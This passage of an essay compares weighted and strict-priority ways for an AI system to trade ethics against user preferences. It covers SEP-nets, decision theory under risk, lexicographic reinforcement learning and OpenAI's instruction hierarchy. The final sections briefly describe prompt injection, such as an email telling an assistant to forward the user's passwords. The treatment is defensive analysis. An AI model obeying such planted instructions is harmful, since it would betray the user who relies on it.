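Suppose a firefighter can choose among three plans. One scores 10 for professionalism and 0 for proximity, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 in total and at least one of the extreme plans scores 5 or more. A weighted sum therefore never selects the compromise, although many people would prefer it to a plan that ignores one value. Fuzzy constraints would select it because they compare plans by their worst score, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the others. The simulated firefighters all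 followed policies that were best for some set of weights, so the tests included nobody who wanted such a compromise.

### Whether values share a scale

A deeper objection to weighing is that some values have no common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find the two options incomparable. Giving each option a single utility number can't represent this, because one number must be higher or the two must be equal. Even when people do make a trade-off, the numbers don't record their reasons.

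Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then tries to combine these evaluations into one ranking, and finally decides. The second stage may leave some pairs of options unranked, and it may use a lexicographic order or minimum standards instead of weights. They offer this as an account of how people decide, not as a design for machines. An assistant that noticed an unranked pair could ask the user, but this is less helpful when the values belong to different people. The seller can say how much the tone matters, but has no special authority over how much the buyer's interests count.

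One reply is that people who accept a decision procedure have already accepted a trade-off, whether or not they can state it. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, shows how to calculate the trade-off from behaviour. Consider a self-driving car that brakes when its estimate of danger exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly makes the car detect more pedestrians but also causes more needless stops. If the designer chose the threshold to minimize the total cost of errors, the two effects must balance there, which gives:

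cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed pedestrian = r × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the proportion of cases in which there is a pedestrian, and r is how fast the detection rate rises compared with the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. Suppose r is 1. On a desert road where p is 1 percent, the formula gives 1/99, so the car's threshold implies that missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. In a crowded city where p is 10 percent, the same threshold implies that it is only 9 times as bad. Bontempi gives the example of a car trained in Arizona and driven in Naples. An Italian driver who accepts its style of driving implicitly gives human life less weight than the designers intended.

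Bontempi recovered the ratios for 20 simulated systems, and the method could be useful for exposing trade-offs that users hadn't noticed. I think it only partly answers the objection, because it assumes that the behaviour minimizes a weighted sum, which is the point in dispute. The driver in Naples probably doesn't know the car's error rates, and might stop using the car after hearing the figure of 9. Someone who accepts a car's behaviour without knowing about the trade-off hasn't judged that the trade-off is right.

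In the car listing example, behaviour also reveals only a lower bound on the weight w. An assistant that always writes DL when all four listings are available could have any w above 3. Its designers don't need to decide whether deceiving a buyer is 4 or 400 times as bad as losing a lively tone, as long as they are confident that it is more than 3 times as bad.

### When people accept a broken rule

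With weights, an exception is made when the gain is large enough, but people often make exceptions for other reasons. In a well-known example from legal theory, a rule bans vehicles from a park. Read literally, it would keep out ambulances and wheelchairs, which should obviously be allowed, but let in drones, which may be just as disruptive. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes the resulting tension for artificial agents, which have to respect norms but also deviate from them when blind obedience would lead to worse outcomes.

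People can make an exception to a moral rule without rejecting it. *Sidetracked by trolleys* makes this point about experiments in which participants can harm one person to save several. Few participants always choose the greater total benefit. Most vary from case to case, which would make no sense if they had given up the rule against harming people. They seem to treat it as a rule that other considerations can outweigh.

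Edmond Awad and eight colleagues studied such exceptions in a more ordinary setting. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, they recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the data of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in line at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security, read about people who wanted to cut in, and answered yes or no to whether cutting in was acceptable. Of the 25 scenarios, 12 were set at the deli, 7 at the bathroom and 6 at the airport.

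The proportions in the appendix of the 2024 journal version give these rates:

| Place | Reason for cutting in | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | a diabetic urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | a customer dropped a spoon and needs another | 85% |
| Airport | the flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Deli | a customer wants a refill of tap water | 56% |
| Deli | a customer wants to buy another soda | 31% |
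| Deli | a new customer wants a sandwich | 21% |
| Airport | the flight leaves in 3 hours | 19% |

No simple rule explains these answers. If participants had applied "no cutting in", they would have rejected every case. A rule that lets people cut in unless they want the main service, such as buying food at the deli, doesn't fit the answers either. Nearly everyone agreed that the diabetic could cut in for the main service, and almost half refused the customer who only wants water.

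Participants also rated the consequences of each case. They estimated how much better or worse off it would leave the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They rated how likely the case was, and how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in. Half of them answered these questions before judging the cases, and half afterwards. The order made no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios, so thinking about consequences first didn't seem to change people's minds. The researchers suggest that participants were already considering them. (The proportions in the appendix only fit groups that add up to 400, so this comparison probably includes people who failed the attention check.)

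### "What if everyone did this?"

The rating about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the judgements. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning universalization. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* reviews other evidence for it, including an experiment about a new fishing hook. If a few people use the hook, they catch more fish and nobody suffers, but if many do, the fish population collapses. Adults and children judged such cases as universalization would predict.

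This test works well for the car listing. If every seller hid serious faults, buyers would stop trusting listings and honest sellers would suffer too, but hardly anyone would notice if every seller left out broken ashtrays. The test separates the two omissions without comparing the seller's gain with the buyer's loss.

A related test is whether the people a rule protects would agree to the exception. Levine and colleagues (2024) call this a virtual bargain, in which a person imagines a negotiation and uses its result to judge whether breaking the rule is permissible. Awad and colleagues give the example of taking coffee from a colleague's desk, which may be fine if the colleague would agree because they expect to need some of yours one day. A dealer buying cars for scrap might similarly agree to a listing that doesn't mention an oil leak, but a family buying their only car would not.

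Participants' ratings of how much the person cutting in would benefit had little effect on their judgements. The researchers conclude that participants generally thought about the cost to others and not the benefit to the cutter. If so, this counts against weighing, which considers the user's gain as well as the cost to others. But the test compared people who gave different ratings for the same scenario. Those who thought the diabetic would benefit more were no more likely to find cutting in acceptable. This doesn't show that need is irrelevant, and the difference in judgements between the diabetic and the customer who wants a sandwich suggests that it matters a great deal. A similar study, which *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses to test language models, varied need directly. Its 403 participants read scenarios that differed in how long the person would delay the line, how badly off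 they would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting in violated the function of the line.

### SEP-nets

To model these judgements, Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets to SEP-nets (scenario-evaluation-preference networks), which have three kinds of variables:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting in. They have no preference tables, because the person judging doesn't choose the situation.
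- Evaluation variables record estimates, such as the effect on the last person in line. A function calculates each one from the situation.
- Preference variables describe the choice, such as whether to allow cutting in. They have tables like those of a CP-net, whose rows can depend on the other two kinds of variables.

To find the best choice, a program fixes the situation, calculates the evaluations and reads the preferred value from the table. It never ranks outcomes from different situations, so they are incomparable. A CP-net can already make outcomes incomparable by leaving out a feature's table, as with the bobcats in Cattown, so the new part is the evaluation functions in the middle.

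For the car listing, the scenario variables could be the type of fault and the type of buyer. One evaluation variable could estimate what would happen if every seller in this situation omitted the fault. The table for disclosure would rank D first if the estimated outcome is bad, and otherwise match the seller's preference. The assistant would then disclose an oil leak to private buyers but could leave it out for scrap dealers.

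An arrow can also go directly from the situation to the choice. Awad and colleagues link this to psychology's distinction between fast and slow thinking. The direct arrow represents a quick rule, such as never letting anyone cut in at the airport, and the route through the evaluations represents deliberation about an exception. Their data supported a direct arrow from the place, since people judged the airport cases differently from the others. However, the researchers compared four reasons for cutting in at each place, and the reasons differed between places. The airport reasons may simply have been weaker.

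### Whether the model predicts judgements

The 2022 version of the paper proposed SEP-nets without testing their predictions. The 2024 version tested them by cross-validation. The researchers split the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. Each model used the place, the reason and a participant's own ratings to predict whether that participant would accept a case.

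SEP-Table, the better of the two SEP-nets, works by majority vote. For each rating except the benefit to the cutter, it finds which quarter of the range of answers the participant's rating falls in and looks up how most people in that quarter judged the same case. It then takes the majority of the six results. If there is a tie, it uses the more common judgement for the place.

| Model | Correct predictions |
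|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% |
| XGBoost (a standard method based on decision trees) | 78.7% |
| SEP-SVM (the other SEP-net) | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| Ensemble of 100 neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% |

The best SEP-net only equals XGBoost on accuracy, although Awad and colleagues say their model outperforms the competitors. SEP-net's advantages are that it trains about five times as fast and that a person can follow how it reaches an answer.

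The paper does not compare SEP-nets with a simpler program that ignores the ratings and always gives the majority answer for the scenario. From the proportions in the appendix, I calculate that such a program would be right about 72 percent of the time. Two of the competing models did no better. The participants' own ratings, which SEP-nets were designed to use, therefore add roughly seven percentage points.

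More importantly, the test doesn't include new situations. SEP-Table learns separate lookups for each place and reason, so it can predict how another participant will judge the diabetic's case, but it has no lookup for a reason outside the original twenty-five. Awad and colleagues stress that people can judge exceptions they have never seen, and an assistant would need the same ability. It would also have to estimate the consequences itself, whereas the model received each participant's ratings of them as input.

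### From accepted exceptions to justified ones

Even a perfect prediction would only show what people accept. The 2022 version states this limit, calling the work a contribution to descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, rather than normative ethics, the study of what is right. Most participants might accept an exception out of prejudice or because they hadn't considered someone's interests. The researchers collected no demographic data, so we can't tell whose opinions the figures represent.

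People also disagree about many exceptions. Participants split almost evenly over whether a traveller who had left a jacket at the check-in counter could cut in line. A system that follows the majority would decide this case by one or two votes. Requiring 80 percent agreement before breaking a rule would be more cautious, but someone has to choose that number, just as someone has to choose w.

The stakes are also higher when an assistant helps to deceive someone. A person who wrongly cuts in line at a deli delays everyone by a minute, and the people affected can see it and object. The buyer of a car doesn't know that the assistant made an exception. Sellers can also invent emergencies. The universalization test can account for this if the assistant asks what would happen if every seller who claimed to be in an emergency hid the fault, rather than only those in a real one.

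## What strict priority does when outcomes are uncertain

In the listings so far, the assistant knew whether the fault was disclosed or hidden. It can't be as sure what a buyer will understand. Someone may skim a lively description and miss the sentence about the oil leak, so even an honest listing has some chance of misleading them. People who favour strict priority and people who favour weighing disagree most clearly when the assistant has to compare chances of a bad outcome. A large enough weight on ethics can lead to the same choices as strict priority when outcomes are certain, but no single weight always does when they are uncertain.

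### The axiom that strict priority gives up

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 1 percent chance that a listing misleads the buyer and a 99 percent chance that it doesn't. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based the theory on axioms, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state as follows:

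- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

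Someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a single number, its utility, and rank lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability.

Strict priority violates continuity. Suppose the buyer would understand either a lively listing or a dull one, and the seller prefers the lively one. Misleading the buyer is worse than both. Continuity requires that, at some probability of misleading the buyer, a gamble between that outcome and the lively listing is exactly as good as the dull listing. Under strict priority no such probability exists, because the gamble is worse than the dull listing if there is any chance of misleading the buyer and better if there is none.

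In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) are enough to represent preferences by giving each outcome a list of utilities instead of a single one. To compare two lotteries, we average each utility separately and then compare the averages lexicographically, so the second averages matter only if the first are equal. Anyone who accepts these three axioms must therefore either put everything on one scale or use a lexicographic order.

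Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many utilities the list contains. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough under an axiom they call Safety First. The axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any lottery with some chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still has to hold among the safe outcomes. Each safe outcome then gets 0 as its first utility and an ordinary utility as its second, while the unsafe outcome gets −1 and 0. A lottery's average first utility is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the system minimizes that probability before it considers anything else.

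In one example, an agent moves across a map for four steps, and leaving certain places carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. From one starting point, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. From another, the two directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward.

Safety First treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. If misleading a buyer is unsafe, then under Safety First a listing that is certain to mislead about an ashtray is just as bad as one that is certain to mislead about an oil leak. Hausner's theorem allows finer distinctions, but someone has to specify them.

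### A difference of one buyer in ten thousand

Suppose listing A has a 1.00 percent chance of misleading a buyer and an average value of 10 to the seller, on a scale from 0 to 10. Listing B has a 0.99 percent chance and a value of 0. Strict priority selects B, so the seller loses all 10 points of value so that one fewer buyer in 10,000 is misled. The result is even worse in practice, because nobody can estimate such risks to a hundredth of a percentage point, and errors in the estimates would often decide which listing the seller gets.

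A system that weighs a penalty for misleading a buyer against the seller's preferences would also choose B if the penalty exceeded 100,000 on the seller's scale, because 100,000 times the difference in risk is 10. If the difference were a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, the penalty would have to exceed 10 million. The difference can be arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty reproduces strict priority in every case.

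Treating an outcome as infinitely bad doesn't work either. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but they have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an average utility of minus infinity, so they count as equally good and the doctor may choose any of them. With a separate utility for deaths, the doctor has to choose the safest drug, as most people would expect.

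Strict priority works well for the doctor because the drugs differ only in their risks, but it is much less plausible when something else is at stake. In another of Smith's examples, a friend has a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, with a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. If avoiding deaths takes strict priority over avoiding headaches, you have to stay at home, even if the drive could cure a million headaches.

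### Slack

One fix is to let an option fall short of the best ethical value by some amount, called the slack. The assistant finds the safest listing, keeps every listing whose risk is at most 0.05 percentage points higher, and lets the seller choose among those. The seller in the example then gets A.

To see what can go wrong, change B's numbers and add a third listing:

| Listing | Chance of misleading a buyer | Value to the seller |
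|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 10 |
| B | 0.96% | 5 |
| C | 0.92% | 0 |

If only A and B are available, A is within the slack and the seller chooses it. Adding C, which nobody wants, lowers the best available risk to 0.92 percent. A is then 0.08 percentage points above the best, which puts it outside the slack, so the seller gets B instead. A cautious reviewer could therefore block A by drafting a safer listing that nobody intends to publish.

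The assistant could instead apply the slack to two listings at a time, choosing the safer one if their risks differ by more than 0.05 points and the more valuable one otherwise. A then beats B, and B beats C, because the risks in each pair differ by only 0.04 points. But C beats A, because their risks differ by 0.08 points. Every listing loses to another one, so the assistant has no best choice.

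The table shows what several rules select from the same listings:

| Rule | From A and B | From A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | B | C |
| Misleading a buyer costs 10,000 | A | A |
| Misleading a buyer costs 15,000 | B | C |
| Slack of 0.05 points from the safest listing | A | B |
| Fixed limit of 1 percent | A | A |

Only the slack rule switches from A to B when C appears. Under strict priority and at a cost of 15,000, the choice also changes, but to C, the new listing, as we would expect if C is better. The slack rule behaves oddly because it measures risk against the other available options.

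### A fixed limit on risk

A fixed limit avoids this problem, because whether a listing passes doesn't depend on the alternatives. The assistant lets the seller choose among all listings with a risk of at most 1 percent and minimizes the risk only if none passes.

However, the risks add up across requests. Suppose the assistant handles 100 requests, and each resulting listing has an independent 0.9 percent chance of misleading a buyer. Every listing passes, but the chance that at least one misleads a buyer is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60 percent.

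A limit can also favour tossing a coin. Suppose one listing has a 2 percent risk and a value of 10, and another has no risk and no value. The first exceeds the limit, so the assistant should choose the second. But a coin toss between them has an overall risk of 1 percent, which is within the limit, and an average value of 5, so the rule ranks it above the safe listing. This violates independence, which requires that if the safe listing ranks above the risky one, it also ranks above a coin toss between the two.

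Shakerinava and colleagues point out the same contrast for longer series of decisions. In a constrained decision problem, an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping others within limits. Its best policy may have to choose some actions at random, and may depend on where the agent is likely to start. For example, if a limit applies to the average risk across two websites, how much risk the assistant may take on one depends on how many requests come from the other. With strict priority, by contrast, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some policy without any randomness is best from every starting point.

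The proof assumes that later utilities count for less than earlier ones. In the Safety First model, a disaster counts the same whenever it happens, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that model. If the number of steps is fixed, we can still find a best policy that uses no randomness by working backwards from the last step.

### The argument from risk

Philosophers have argued against absolute moral rules by pointing to the way risks add up. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) traces the debate to Robert Nozick's 1974 work on rights. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Jackson 2006) gives a well-known version of the argument. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose shooting is absolutely wrong if the skier doesn't mean to harm anyone, but we aren't sure what the skier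 intends.

The rule might allow us to shoot when the chance of innocence is below some limit. We can then imagine two skiers who threaten separate groups, each with a chance of innocence slightly below the limit. Considered separately, each shooting is allowed, but if we shoot both skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is above the limit.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) extends the argument to every theory that gives some considerations strict priority. Such a theory has three ways to treat an action that might be wrong. If any probability of wrongness is enough to forbid it, almost everything is forbidden, because nearly any action might break a promise we have forgotten. If only certainty is enough, the rule almost never applies. If the theory sets a threshold in between, it violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".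 Under this principle, if each of two actions is right whether or not we perform the other, performing both is right too.

One reply is to apply the limit to a whole series of actions. To keep the total risk of 100 listings below 1 percent, each could have a risk of only about 0.01 percent. For a million listings, each could have a risk of only about one in 100 million. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Any court system that hears millions of cases will almost certainly punish someone innocent, however careful it is with each defendant. A limit on each agent's total risk also makes the standard depend on what the agent has already done. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in its next case than a new jury would, and an assistant might have to refuse one seller because of the risks it took for another.

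Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. A hundred buyers who each face a 0.9 percent risk would then have no complaint, even though at least one of them will probably get the wrong idea. Huemer answers with an example from war in which the limit is 10 percent. A soldier could end the war by shooting a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million inhabitants, and destroying it. The limit forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10 percent. An assistant that deliberately deceived one buyer in 200, chosen at random, would likewise stay within a limit of 1 percent per buyer.

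A separate rule against deliberate deception would still need a limit on how much doubt it allows. Some philosophers hold that the absolute rule covers only what people intend, not the side effects they foresee. Sellers can often be sure that they aren't trying to mislead anyone, even if they can't be sure that every buyer will understand, but they may still be unsure whether what they deliberately say is true. Suppose a seller has been told that the oil leak was repaired, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this is false, and deliberately writes "leak repaired". Whether that counts as deliberately stating a falsehood depends on where the limit is set. Huemer raises this objection with the example of intentionally harming someone who may or may not be innocent.

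### Ignoring very small risks

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance if we use a more flexible decision theory. In Smith's description, the proposal gives each outcome a list of utilities, as in Hausner's theorem, and leaves out any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold can vary with the stakes and the time available. If the threshold is higher than the risk of a fatal accident on a short drive, you may drive to fetch the painkillers.

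This doesn't help with the first pair of listings, A and B, unless the threshold is above 0.99 percent. Risks above the threshold keep their full priority, so the difference between 1.00 and 0.99 percent still outweighs everything the seller wants.

Another problem, Smith points out, is that the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned ones, the rest are painkillers, and we ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is one in 10 million, so if we count each pill as a separate outcome, we can ignore all ten. We can also ignore every harmless pill, which leaves no outcomes to consider. An assistant could likewise ignore the risk of misleading a buyer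 by treating misunderstandings about the engine, the brakes and the gearbox as separate risks.

Lee-Stronach's remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most likely one. This always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

Smith therefore suggests ignoring outcomes for being abnormal rather than for being improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, such as a brake failure. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not, even if the pile is divided into individual pills. Smith still uses probabilities for the remaining risks.

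This solves the problem of division but separates risks that many people would treat alike. Swallowing the one poisoned pill in a billion would need no special explanation either, so we couldn't ignore that risk, even though the drive we can ignore may be more dangerous. The approach also stops small risks from adding up, because on Smith's definition a set of possible accidents is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member. That satisfies Huemer's principle about two rights. But if a fatal crash is abnormal enough to ignore on one drive, it remains so over a billion drives, even though some crash is then practically certain. An assistant that answers millions of requests needs a rule that takes such totals into account.

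Huemer proposes replacing strict priority with finite weights. If a wrong that is certain to occur counts for W, a probability p of the same wrong counts for p × W. The risks of many actions then add up in the ordinary way, and no threshold is needed. In a thesis, Lee-Stronach replies that critics attribute too rigid a structure to absolutist theories, and that most of these theories can handle risk with a suitable form of expected value.

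The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If misleading a buyer carries a penalty of 20,000 and the scale for the seller's preferences stops at 10, any difference in risk above 0.05 percentage points outweighs whatever the seller wants. The seller's preferences can outweigh smaller differences. This is close to what slack was supposed to achieve, but it produces no cycles and doesn't depend on which other listings are available.

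The upper limit on the scale is essential. Smith discusses a version for headaches in which the first counts for 1, the second for ½, the third for ¼ and so on. The total never reaches 2, so a death that counts for 2 outweighs any number of headaches. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently, since the hundredth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's but counts for almost nothing. The objection is weaker for the car listing, where the scale only limits how much one seller can gain from one listing.

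### Learning strict priorities by trial and error

Slack and thresholds also matter to engineers who use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to several rewards in strict order of priority. Earlier algorithms of this kind existed, but the paper proves that its algorithms learn the intended policies under certain conditions.

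One group of their algorithms estimates how much of each reward every action will eventually bring. To choose an action, the system does the following:

1. It finds the highest estimate for the most important reward.
2. It keeps all actions whose estimates are within a small tolerance of the highest.
3. It repeats this for each further reward, using only the actions it has kept.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random.

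The tolerance is how far an action may fall short of the best available one. Without it, the system would hardly ever consider the second reward, because the estimates for two equally good actions are rarely identical while the system is still learning. Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms learn the strict-priority policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, but that difference is usually unknown in advance.

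With a larger tolerance τ, the system may eventually lose up to τ / (1 − γ) of the most important reward, where the discount factor γ is the value of a reward relative to the same reward one step earlier. If γ is 0.99, the loss can be 100 times the tolerance, so small concessions add up here too.

Another group of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. They optimize the first reward and then improve the second, with a penalty if the first falls too far below the level it reached. The penalty grows as long as the shortfall continues. Each step amounts to maximizing a weighted sum, but the weights adapt to the problem. An algorithm can therefore approximate strict priority in a particular environment, even though no fixed weight works in every environment.

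Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms with three that maximize a reward under safety constraints. The results were mixed:

- In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, all three learned quite safe behaviour, and one of them earned more reward than the other safe algorithms.
- On a grid with unsafe squares and random movements, that same algorithm was the safest but earned no reward at all. The other two were about as safe as most of their competitors and earned the most reward.
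- At a busy road junction, every algorithm collided about as often as a car that acted at random, though they all got better at reaching their destination.

The researchers describe the last result as failing gracefully, because the system improves on the second objective when the first is too difficult. That seems generous for a car. A system that can't find a safer action treats the available actions as equally safe and chooses among them by its lower-priority goal. The two-rank lexicographic rule likewise followed the seller's wishes when every available listing was forbidden. A designer who wants the car to stop in this situation has to also require a minimum level of safety before it drives at all.

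The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training the most important task first. In each situation, the system then bans any action whose value for that task is too far below the best action's, and learns the next task using only the remaining actions. A banned action has a value of minus infinity. Such a value made all of the doctor's drugs equal, but that doesn't happen here because the best action for the first task is always allowed.

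The researchers tested the method in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an arch-shaped obstacle. When they combined the two separately trained tasks without further training, the agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the arch. After further training, it learned to go around, again without collisions. The comparison methods all lost their perfect safety records after they started learning the second task. The researchers had to set the allowed shortfall by hand, in units of estimated future reward, which are hard to interpret. They suggest looking at a few important situations and choosing a value that excludes the undesirable actions.

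A system can avoid an obstacle at every moment, but it is harder to give priority to something it only has to achieve eventually. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies fixed thresholds, such as arriving within 30 minutes, rather than slack, such as taking at most 20 percent longer than the fastest route. In one of the paper's mazes, the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad squares. A standard algorithm applies the same threshold to every action, which fails in one of two ways.

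If later rewards count for less, only the final step into the goal reaches the threshold, so until then the system only pursues the goal and ignores the bad squares. If later rewards count in full, every action that leaves the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the system may never go there. An assistant chatting with a buyer could fail in the same way. It can always disclose the leak in a later message, so staying silent meets the threshold each time, and the buyer may never hear about it.

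Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the whole policy instead of testing each action. Their algorithm improves the most important objective still below its threshold, and searches for changes that don't harm the more important ones. In a maze where avoiding bad squares came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first.

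## Ranked instructions in language models

A language model receives most of its priorities as text, often from several people who don't know each other, whereas the learning algorithms of Skalse and colleagues receive theirs as numerical rewards. The company that trained the model sets rules, a business that builds a product on it adds more, and the user makes requests. An email or web page that the model reads during a task may contain further requests. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources and lets the higher-ranked one prevail in a conflict.

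Wallace and colleagues formalized the idea in 2024. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ranking instructions by the type of message they appear in and training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction. It is mainly used for security. If an email tells an assistant to forward the user's passwords, the assistant should ignore the request because the sender has no authority over the assistant.

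Recognizing an instruction can be difficult. A language model first has to work out which sentences are constraints, whereas a program that solves constraint hierarchies is given them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose system message forbids it to share project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. This email is only information if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it contains a request that conflicts with the ban if the user wants the assistant to answer them.

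### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec and its detailed policies | nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
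| Developer | businesses and programmers who build on the model, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults |
| User | people who use the product, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and developers; users can also replace the defaults |
| Guideline | the Model Spec | anyone above, even by implication |

Quoted text, the results of web searches and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone ranked higher grants it. A guideline can be overridden without anyone mentioning it. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

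A user therefore can't override root rules, system rules or the developer's instructions. The root rules are mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the chain of command. Until September 2025, the highest level was called Platform and had the same authority as System, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

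OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the older text and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI did change its explanation of what root rules are for, which now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on breaking laws and exposing private information. It also moved the rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly waive it.

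OpenAI deliberately left most of ethics out of the root level. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec forbids models to adopt the goal of enforcing laws or morality. The 2026 version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, gives the reason that a model undermines people's ability to decide for themselves if it privately decides what a person really wants or what society should choose.

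The same passage is relevant to Sen's smoker, who prefers smoking but wishes they preferred not to. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has made. A system built on Sen's ranking of rankings could follow the same rule by asking people which preferences they would rather have and acting only on their answers.

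### How strict the ranking is

Priority between levels is strict. Ten requests from a user don't outweigh one from the developer, however urgent they are. OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-level messages affect how they interpret higher-level rules, even if a message claims that thousands of people will die. This protects the rules from invented emergencies, like the seller's claim that the rent is due tomorrow, but it also means a user can't get a root rule lifted by describing a real emergency.

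Deciding whether two instructions conflict takes more judgement. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up an assistant for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer never mentioned sports, but OpenAI considers the request contrary to the spirit of the developer's instructions, so the assistant should steer the conversation back to cooking. The more broadly a model interprets the spirit of an instruction, the more conflicts it will find, and it will resolve all of them in favour of the higher-ranked source. Two models with the same strict ranking can therefore behave quite differently if they interpret instructions differently.

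Within a level, the later instruction replaces the earlier one. Constraint hierarchies instead use comparators that weigh or count the errors at each level. Going by message order makes sense in a conversation, because a user who asks for a plain tone after asking for a lively one has probably changed their mind. Message order can't settle a conflict between two root rules, because both are in force from the start, so OpenAI wants the model to do nothing in that case.

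According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version of the Model Spec is organized around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, so the Model Spec necessarily involves trade-offs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

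Anthropic calls its comparable document for its Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as consisting of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Formal preference languages fit rules of action better, because a rule that forbids or favours certain outcomes translates directly into a constraint. Character is harder to express as a constraint. An honest copywriter notices that an oil leak matters to a buyer before anyone gives an instruction about it, but a method for settling conflicts applies only after someone has noticed a conflict.

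### Ranking speakers and ranking outcomes

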